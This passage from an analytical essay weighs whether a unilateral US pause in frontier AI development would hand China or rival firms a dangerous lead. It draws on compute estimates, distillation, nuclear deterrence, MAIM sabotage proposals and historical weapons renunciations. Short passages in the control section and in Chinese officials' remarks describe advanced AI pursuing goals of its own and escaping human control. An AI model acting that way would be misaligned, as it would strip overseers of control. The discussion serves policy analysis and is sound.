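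The gap may have widened since. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported estimates of up to nine months, after the American government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies elsewhere in Asia. Apart from the figure in The Cipher Brief, recent estimates range from about four to ten months.

### What the compute advantage should be worth

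Chinese laboratories are doing surprisingly well given how little compute they have. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP expects this to give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months.

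IFP then estimates that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves China 6.5 months behind, which is close to Epoch AI's measurement.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth 3.25 months. On that basis, distillation helps China as much as having four times the compute would. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Both estimates rely partly on the same experiments, in which smaller models learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

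Other estimates of the compute advantage are a good deal smaller, largely because they measure different things:

- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, gives the United States about nine times China's compute. This compares whole countries. For one leading American laboratory against a Chinese counterpart, his figure is only about 3.5.
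- RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4. This is an older figure, and it includes chips that companies use to serve customers.
- Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the national ratio at 10 in November 2025.

A country's total includes many chips that no frontier laboratory can use, and the ratio between laboratories depends on which ones are compared. For example, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A comparison with Alibaba or ByteDance would presumably show a smaller gap.

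IFP's estimate of how much China gains by following the United States depends heavily on the ratio being 16. At 3.25 months per doubling, a ninefold advantage should give a lead of 10.3 months, so China would be making up less than four months by following. A 3.5-fold advantage should give a lead of 5.9 months, which is shorter than the measured lag, so there would be no catch-up for distillation to explain.

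The ChinaTalk article compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and faces less wind. It suggests that following saves them slightly more time than IFP's estimate of 6.5 months, because distillation is only one of the benefits. Without those benefits, it estimates, they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

### Why a follower slows when the leader slows

Distillation is the best-documented channel. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with Anthropic's models. Anthropic judged these to be attempts at distillation, which its terms of service forbid. According to ChinaTalk, a later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, explains that a developer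 can choose its prompts to target particular skills. Chinese laboratories seem to have concentrated on coding.

Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs generally can't make the student much more capable than the teacher. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on a science benchmark, compared with 71.5% for R1. Even smaller students scored lower. If the leader releases nothing new, its outputs stop improving, and a follower that has already trained on them gains less and less from collecting more.

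According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming told staff that distillation would at best let them keep closing the gap with the leader, and that it would be difficult to surpass the leader this way. The account relies on a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of his remarks. He banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models, though another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

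Followers also copy methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Just knowing that something works helps followers, because they can skip the experiments that failed. They can also buy training data and practice tasks for less a few months after the leader does. A leader that stops research no longer shows that new methods work or pays for new data, so followers gradually run out of things to copy.

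Theft and leaks work in the same way, since a spy can only steal what has already been developed. But a spy who took a laboratory's newest unreleased model could quickly erase most of its lead, whether or not the laboratory had paused. Parrack argues that this makes the American lead unreliable and that slowing down would give laboratories time to improve their security.

None of this would slow China on the first day of an American halt. Its labs would still be working through the latest releases, and a training run that uses a newly copied method may take three months.

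### A six-month American halt, calculated twice

If the United States is 6.5 months ahead and halts development for six months, simple subtraction leaves it half a month ahead. Amodei reasons this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

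China would take longer to catch up if diffusion fades as the gap narrows. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 months behind if they relied on their own compute, and that distillation halves this gap. If their own research continues at its usual pace during the halt and distillation always halves the remaining gap, then after six months they would be seven months behind the halted American models without distillation and 3.5 months behind with it. China would catch up after 13 months rather than 6.5.

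If the lead is L months, and would be C months if it depended on compute alone, a halt of P months leaves a lead of L × (1 − P/C), so the follower catches up when P equals C. This catch-up time is close to the 12 months Gan assumed for a follower starting six months behind.

The next table shows the lead remaining after six months for each compute ratio, using IFP's 3.25 months per doubling and a starting lead of 6.5 months.

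| American compute advantage | Lead expected from compute alone | Lead left by plain subtraction | Lead left if diffusion fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 times | 10.3 months | 0.5 months | 2.7 months |
| 6.4 times | 8.7 months | 0.5 months | 2 months |
| 3.5 times | 5.9 months | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |

After a 12-month halt, only the 16-fold advantage would leave any lead at all, and that would be half a month.

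There is no direct evidence that distillation would keep closing the same share of the gap. Chinese laboratories might close more of it and nearly catch up sooner if the models they distill stopped improving and they had plenty of time, but they would still need their own research to go further. AI that automates research could also make past rates of progress a poor guide to future rates in both countries.

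If the true lead is only three months, subtracting the length of the halt leaves the United States three months behind. If diffusion fades during the halt and the United States has a 16-fold compute advantage, it would still be 1.6 months ahead. But a lead that short might mean that the compute advantage is worth less than IFP thinks, and China would then catch up well before 13 months.

### Slower development and later release

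The calculation above applies to a halt in development. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on development, such as a cap on the compute that laboratories use for research, from a rule that requires them to hold back finished models for longer safety tests.

The article argues that limits on development would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute. A laboratory that gives up half its compute therefore doesn't lose half its capability. By IFP's conversion, halving American compute would reduce the country's compute advantage from 16-fold to eightfold and shorten the lead expected from compute alone from 13 months to about 10.

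Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by looking at research speed. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes a laboratory's research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't run every experiment in parallel. An American laboratory could therefore match a Chinese rival's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. Alternatively, it could use twice the rival's compute for research and still extend its lead. Parrack is discussing pacing, so none of this helps a laboratory that stops research altogether.

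He also thinks that going slower may cause less delay than it appears to, since accidents, failed training runs and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. That is plausible, but he offers it as a possibility, and a rival could learn from those setbacks and avoid them.

Delaying releases has nearly the opposite effect on the lead. If following American laboratories saves Chinese ones six months, and the American laboratories hold their models back for another six, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from. American research continues, so the true gap stays about the same or widens. A measure that dates models by their release could still show the gap narrowing, because the best American models would be unreleased.

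Companies that delay release would still develop ever more capable systems and run them internally, where spies could steal them and the systems might misbehave. Such a delay therefore does little about the dangers of building the models, and evidence that it would preserve the American lead is not evidence that a pause in development would.

### Whether the American advantage would last

The safety of a halt depends on the compute advantage behind it, so the most serious objection is that export controls on chips might fail. Some banned chips already get past them. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire said that, according to the White House, Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American laboratories. Even with that help, a joint assessment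 by the American and British governments put the model about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

If leaks cut the American advantage from 16-fold to fourfold, compute alone would give the United States a lead of 6.5 months, and China would catch up in that time if the United States halted. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but is much less sure after that. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that Chinese chip-making will remain behind in 2027 and 2028, with smuggling as China's main way to keep pace.

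Recent enforcement seems to have had some effect. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Zhipu delayed releases because it lacked chips. Anthropic argues that tighter controls could preserve the American lead through 2028, though it competes with the Chinese companies these controls would hold back.

China could also pool its compute in a single project. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, and the largest American laboratory had a fifth of the American total, that laboratory would have only 1.8 times as much as the pooled Chinese project. By IFP's conversion, that advantage amounts to less than three months.

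This would threaten a plan that relied on one American laboratory to stay ahead. It would threaten a national plan less, because the United States could pool its compute too. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and still have about 17 times as much left for other uses as China would.

To pool chips, Chinese companies would also have to take them away from popular services, including a ByteDance chatbot with about 380 million monthly users. Chan, who testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a tool for the wider economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. An American halt might change their minds by making the lead look winnable.

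Another reply is that Chinese laboratories have learned to get more out of less compute. DeepSeek has invented methods that save a lot of compute, and a shortage of chips gives its researchers a strong reason to look for more such methods. But Epoch AI doubts that followers will find them faster than leaders. Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, so those with more compute can test more ideas. They also pay better. Two of the leaders, Google and OpenAI, developed the modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models.

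Efficient methods also spread in both directions. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish theirs, so an American laboratory that had paused could adopt them when it resumed. These methods would close the gap permanently only if China kept them secret or if they worked much better on small amounts of compute. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough that changes this.

The last reply is that American laboratories are already blocking distillation, so there may soon be little diffusion left to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect anyone collecting outputs in bulk. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that these measures reduce the amount of data collected by 90–99%. OpenAI found that testers trying to recover hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

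These are the companies' own figures, and even Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. A model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers must see the code and the actions that produced it, and a follower can test whether the code works.

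If the defences did work, China's usual lag would grow towards 13 months. But an American halt would then do little to slow Chinese laboratories, which would already be relying on their own research. A six-month halt would reduce the lead from 13 months to seven, and if the halt continued, China would still catch up after 13 months. Blocking distillation therefore wouldn't add to the time gained from diffusion fading during a pause, but it would provide a larger lead at the start and for most of the halt.

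### Rival companies

Leads between companies are much shorter. The first two models in Epoch AI's table of record-setting models since September 2024 are OpenAI's. Google DeepMind took the record on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back with o3 on 16 April. Epoch AI's scores up to May 2026 add four more changes of company:

- Google DeepMind in November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro;
- OpenAI in December, with GPT-5.2;
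- Google DeepMind in February 2026, with Gemini 3.1 Pro;
- OpenAI in March, with GPT-5.4 Pro.

The record passed from one company to another at least six times between September 2024 and May 2026. Counting every new record would exaggerate the turnover, because OpenAI repeatedly broke its own. Google DeepMind led three times, for 16, 23 and 14 days. The December change is doubtful, since GPT-5.2 won by only 0.3 points and trailed by two points in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's scores. Without that change, OpenAI would still have retaken the record in February.

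The table shows the best publicly released model from each of several developers in May 2026. The last column converts points to months at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Model | ECI score | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
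| Moonshot AI (open-weight) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The uncertainty in these scores is larger than the differences between the four American companies, so even their order is unclear. The table also leaves out models that companies kept internal or shared only with selected customers, such as Anthropic's Mythos. By late November, Anthropic had the top public model on a different index, according to Tom's Hardware.

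If OpenAI had halted for six months in May 2026 and its three American rivals had kept their pace, all of them would have passed it within four months. Fading diffusion would hardly have slowed them, because they had large research programmes of their own and could go on learning from one another. The new leader would still have been an American company, and the American lead over China would have shrunk little, if at all.

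Open-weight models further limit how much time a partial pause can gain. Their average lag behind closed models was three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate and four months more recently. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A company that pauses to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation may therefore gain only a few months, even if every other closed laboratory pauses too.

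The premise that rivals would soon overtake whoever pauses is correct for a single company that halts for more than about three months, and sometimes for one that halts for only a few weeks. On nearly all the estimates, it is wrong for a three-month halt by the United States as a whole. A six-month US halt would use up most of the country's lead if the halt is simply subtracted from it, or about half if IFP is right about compute and distillation. A 12-month halt would use up all or nearly all of the lead either way.

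When Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, none had a clear answer about how big it would have to be. The answer depends on how long they want to slow down and what they think China could do with a lead of its own.

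## The argument from military power

For governments, the danger claim is mostly about military power. A country that falls behind risks more than the loss of customers a company would face, because a rival may be able to coerce it. For this reason, many people who would welcome a pause by every developer oppose an American-only pause.

### How better AI could become power over other countries

The models that write software and help with research can also help armed forces. A model that is good at finding software flaws can break into an enemy's networks. One that can search satellite images and sensor data might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which survive in wartime because they are hard to find. If AI speeds up engineering, it could also lead to better drones and missile defences, or weapons nobody has thought of yet.

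A country far enough ahead in AI would have a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work.) Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the argument in 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI is rapidly improving itself, because AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in those months. He thought the leader could then destroy a rival's forces without heavy losses, even if the rival had nuclear weapons.

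The argument does not depend on a lead large enough for world domination. A country with a moderate lead might read its rival's secret communications, threaten its power grid or win a war over Taiwan, then use the fear of worse to extract concessions. Nuclear weapons give little protection against some of these threats, since hardly any government would start a nuclear war over a blackout.

American officials talk in these terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Amodei expected projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run alignment risks that American companies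 were trying to prevent. Even without an accident, he wrote, those projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. If he is right, a country that paused alone would help create the danger it most feared.

### The comparison with nuclear disarmament

Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, argued against stopping alone in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, which had cited him. He strongly supports agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once while Russia and China kept theirs. Russia and China could then extort concessions from NATO, and the remaining nuclear states could still go to war with each other.

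He thinks an American slowdown without a firm agreement would have a similar effect. It would narrow the gap between the countries, leaving less room for caution or a pause when AI became most dangerous.

Shulman also conceded that one-sided arms cuts can be a great gesture of good faith if they leave a deterrent. A country needs only a fairly small arsenal to deter an attack, so it can give up many warheads and stay about as safe. He thinks it would lose far more by giving up a lead in AI.

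The pauses that people actually propose are closer to a halt in building warheads than to nuclear disarmament, because a country that stops training stronger models keeps the ones it has, along with its nuclear weapons. Such a pause would resemble disarmament only if AI advanced so fast that neither last year's models nor nuclear weapons gave any protection against this year's models.

Amodei prefers a different nuclear comparison, likening a slowdown in self-improving AI to treaties that capped the number of missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* quotes his claim that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices "relatively little strategic advantage". But he was describing a limit that both sides accept, so the comparison is weak evidence about a country that slows down alone.

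In the forum exchange, another commenter suggested three ways a lone pause might not make the race tighter. The other country could gain such a large lead that it had more room for caution than anyone had before. It could feel less hurried and pause too. Or it could slow down because it had been copying the leader and smuggling in its chips. Shulman thought the first two possible but less likely. He saw some truth in the third, but expected the gap to close anyway, with most of the slowing coming early, when it matters less. The estimates of diffusion in the previous section support his view that the gap would close, but suggest this would happen more slowly than he may have assumed.

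### Whether a lead of months is enough

People who expect a decisive advantage often imagine a threshold beyond which a country's AI lets it overpower anyone whose AI has not crossed it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the distance between rivals may matter more. If AI capability rose in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but be unable to defeat one at level 29.

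Whether a lead of months is enough depends on how much progress happens in that time. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a decade is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. At ten times the normal rate, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of ordinary progress. That would be a serious advantage in a war, but armies have often fought opponents whose equipment was six years newer. If progress were 100 times as fast as normal, the same lead would equal 58 years, and Aschenbrenner would probably be right.

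The leader would also have to keep its lead while it turned new technology into weapons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises American policy for assuming that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent strategic position, even though AI spreads through many channels. Theft is the quickest of these channels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state. They doubt that a company could reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes.

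If leads are short-lived, a Chinese lead gained during an American pause should be short-lived too, because the United States could also copy and steal. This helps the case for a pause, but less than it may seem to, because an American lead would also be an unreliable source of time for safety work, whether or not the country paused.

### Factories, armies and nuclear weapons

Bauschard complains that warnings about a Chinese lead rarely say what China would lead in. A country could have the best model for mathematics and still be behind in robotics or cyber defence. Even with better models, someone has to mine the minerals for drones, build the factories, train the engineers and get the drones to the battlefield. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that AI would quickly bring military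 dominance. On this view, having many of the most important weapons matters more.

These bottlenecks aren't clearly a reason for the United States to pause. According to The Cipher Brief, China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. If manufacturing matters that much, China could be the stronger military power if it matched American AI, and an American might reasonably see better AI as a way to make up for having fewer factories.

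Hacking is different because it needs no factories. An intelligence agency can use a new model within days of getting it, and the model may find flaws that older ones missed. A lead of a few months is therefore most plausibly useful for hacking. The attackers would still have to get past the other side's defences, and the target country can repair its systems and retaliate.

Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to outright domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. The attacker would have to find the submarines and mobile launchers, disable the systems that command them or shoot down whatever was launched. The attack would have to succeed almost completely. Against a country with 300 warheads, stopping 99% of them would leave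 three, which could destroy three cities. No leader could fully test such an attack in advance, and a mistake could kill millions of people.

A country far behind in technology can still deter attack with nuclear weapons. North Korea is decades behind the United States in most military technology, yet its small nuclear arsenal makes an American invasion very dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

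Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, however, raises the possibility that the first superintelligence would yield a "wonder weapon" able to get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Rendall and colleagues liken people trying to predict a superintelligence's abilities to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but it isn't evidence that a disarming attack would work. During a pause, a government could also reduce the risk with more submarines, better-protected command systems or older equipment that nobody can hack remotely.

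### Whether a government could control what it built

A decisive advantage from AI is useful to a country only if the country controls the AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda published in 2025, argues that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so using them to seek dominance may be "a fundamentally flawed strategy". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the rapid self-improvement that would make a short lead decisive would also make the AI harder to control. The people most worried about a sudden Chinese advantage are thus often worried about a scenario in which China might not control the AI, and so might not have the advantage.

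Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This isn't quite fair, because Amodei thinks China might either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which would endanger democracies.

If nobody can control very capable AI, being ahead protects no one, and the only remedy is not to build it. If American companies can control it and Chinese companies can't, the United States has a safety reason to stay ahead, even apart from any concern about Chinese military power. The military argument is strongest when both countries can control their AI, which is also when a pause is least needed.

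Government control can be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. They also note that Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use part of its lead to work on safety and then head an international safety regime. His plan depends on an American government wanting to do this, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

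### How preparing for a race can start one

In a security dilemma, a country does something to protect itself, a rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. For example, the United States might extend its lead in AI so that it has time to be careful later. China can't observe that intention. It sees a rival building the means to overpower it, and may speed up its own AI development or prepare for war. Nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles and aircraft in satellite images, so each side may assume the worst.

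Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game between two countries to illustrate how this affects the case for racing. The table shows one country's payoffs, first as supporters of a race might see them and then after the two philosophers' changes.

| Choices | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
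| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from a mutual race because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff from racing alone because a decisive advantage is doubtful. With these changes, racing is no longer better than holding back when the rival holds back. When the rival races, racing still yields 1 and holding back 0, so a country has no reason to pause in the revised game if its rival is certain to continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, which they consider unrealistic. They add that losing to a rival might be much better than human extinction, which would make racing less attractive than it is in their game.

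Their argument depends on one country's choice affecting the other's. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the first country does. Holding back is then better only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same under the original payoffs, or more than one-third likely under the revised ones. If the first country's choice has no effect on the rival's, holding back is never better. The philosophers use the payoffs only to rank the outcomes, so these thresholds are illustrative. Still, they show how much of the dispute is about whether restraint would influence China.

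A race could also provoke an attack, because a country that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to attack first. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the companies' work. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race adds to the existing risk of a war over the island. Rendall and colleagues also worry that countries falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

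Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war. Many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and the researchers think governments would be more likely to take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

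An American pause would reduce China's reason to attack, provided China could see that the pause was real. But if China then approached a decisive advantage, the United States would have the same reason to attack China.

### Deterring a race with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this danger into a form of restraint, through a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, any country considering a bid to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would have little reason to try. The rivals could start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the project's data centres.

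In January 2025, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But by March he and his co-authors were warning that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage. They also recognised the temptation to race anyway. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they wrote that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

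Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The main weakness critics have found in MAIM is that progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the plan has no clear line that a country must not cross, and that rivals couldn't monitor one properly. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) likewise argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal admits. A country that misjudged its rival's progress could attack a harmless project, or wait until sabotage was useless.

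Sabotage also might not achieve enough. MIRI questions whether it could prevent progress, and Wildeford argues for the claim in his title, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that destroying data centres doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips, so a country could eventually train dangerous AI without a large data centre that others could see and attack. They expect deterrence to slow progress at most, and they worry about escalation, particularly if projects were so well defended that only bombing would work.

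In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. They conclude that threats of sabotage are likely whatever anyone recommends, so the task is to make those threats less dangerous. This is a good answer to critics who think governments could decline to threaten each other, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments can't see enough of a rival's AI development.

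If MAIM works even moderately well, a lone pause is less dangerous than Shulman fears, because a country that paused but maintained its spies and cyber forces could still disrupt a rival that was about to gain a decisive advantage. If MAIM doesn't work, countries can't count on deterrence, whether to protect a lead or to stay safe while behind.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient so that it is less tempting to attack. The approach draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers made their rivalry more stable. One advantage for a paused country is that much of the work, such as protecting data centres and networks, doesn't require the newest models.

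### How Washington and Beijing see a slowdown

The idea of a decisive advantage has influenced American policy for several years. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release in 2022, members of the Biden administration increasingly believed that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI first.

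The Trump administration continued to describe AI development as a race, but used the idea to argue for less regulation. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win that race. But the administration also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government isn't always behaving as if it were in a race.

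Transformer also shows how American companies have benefited from the race. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors, and Scale AI and the software company Palantir won large military contracts while warning about China. Companies can profit from these claims, which is a reason to check them, but the claims may still be true.

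China's leaders seem less worried than American ones about losing control of AI soon. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less compute and believe a runaway acceleration is still a long way off. Policymakers appear to agree. They care more about secure supply chains and political risks, such as chatbots that give forbidden answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. Chan sees little reason for them to accept a slowdown when they don't expect a crisis and their companies are trying to catch up.

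They also have reason to suspect that a slowdown would preserve American dominance, since the United States would stay ahead throughout if Amodei's plan worked. China has dismissed the American proposals as Cold War "fearmongering", which is consistent with this suspicion. People outside China have a similar complaint. The Times of Israel reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would be deciding how fast the technology should advance.

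Chan describes two worries that China shares with the United States, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the head of China's main security agency warned that enemies could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. An American security company then used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly break into accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. President Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in July 2026, and an official at the Cyberspace Administration later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American incidents. Each government also fears that the other will use AI to improve its weapons.

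China could still be racing in secret. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that American actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But he can judge only from public evidence. Even if he is right about the present, Chinese leaders could decide to race if they became convinced that the United States was seeking a permanent advantage.

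### Which pauses would weaken a country's armed forces

A halt to all use of frontier AI would come closest to the disarmament in Shulman's comparison. Soldiers and intelligence analysts would lose tools they already had, and network defenders would have to work without AI against attackers who still used it. A country that imposed such a halt alone would become weaker immediately, even if its rival never built a better model.

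Halting the training of stronger models has a much smaller immediate effect. The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces need models that they have tested, certified and built into their systems, rather than the newest ones. It notes that certification can take the American military more than a year. For ordinary military uses, a 12-month halt in training would therefore change little while it lasted, because the forces would still be introducing models that companies had finished before it began. They could use the time to catch up on that work. The halt would affect them later, through a gap in the supply of new models.

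A halt would affect cyber operations sooner. The United States would start with the better models, but on the earlier estimates China would pass them in roughly six to 13 months, and its hackers might then find flaws that American defenders couldn't. The government could reduce the damage by first using existing models to find and repair as many flaws as possible. A slowdown that kept American progress at least level with China's would avoid most of this problem.

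The distinction between using AI and training it matters much less if Aschenbrenner is right. When AI is improving itself quickly, military power could depend almost entirely on who has the latest model, and a country that had stopped training would soon be defending itself with obsolete systems.

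## What biological weapons and other one-sided renunciations show

Governments have sometimes stopped a weapons programme without waiting for their rivals to do the same. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and this is the best example for those who claim that partial pauses are dangerous. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons in 1972, then secretly spent the next two decades developing them.

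### Why the United States stopped

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those designed to incapacitate rather than kill. It would continue only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. Nixon hoped that other countries would follow, but he did not make the decision conditional on their doing so, and his government seems not to have discussed it with Moscow beforehand.

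*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces the decision to a review that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, began in May. The president's science advisers reported that germs acted slowly, deteriorated in storage and had unpredictable effects in the field. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". The United States already had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal, and it kept its chemical weapons, which officials thought more useful as a deterrent.

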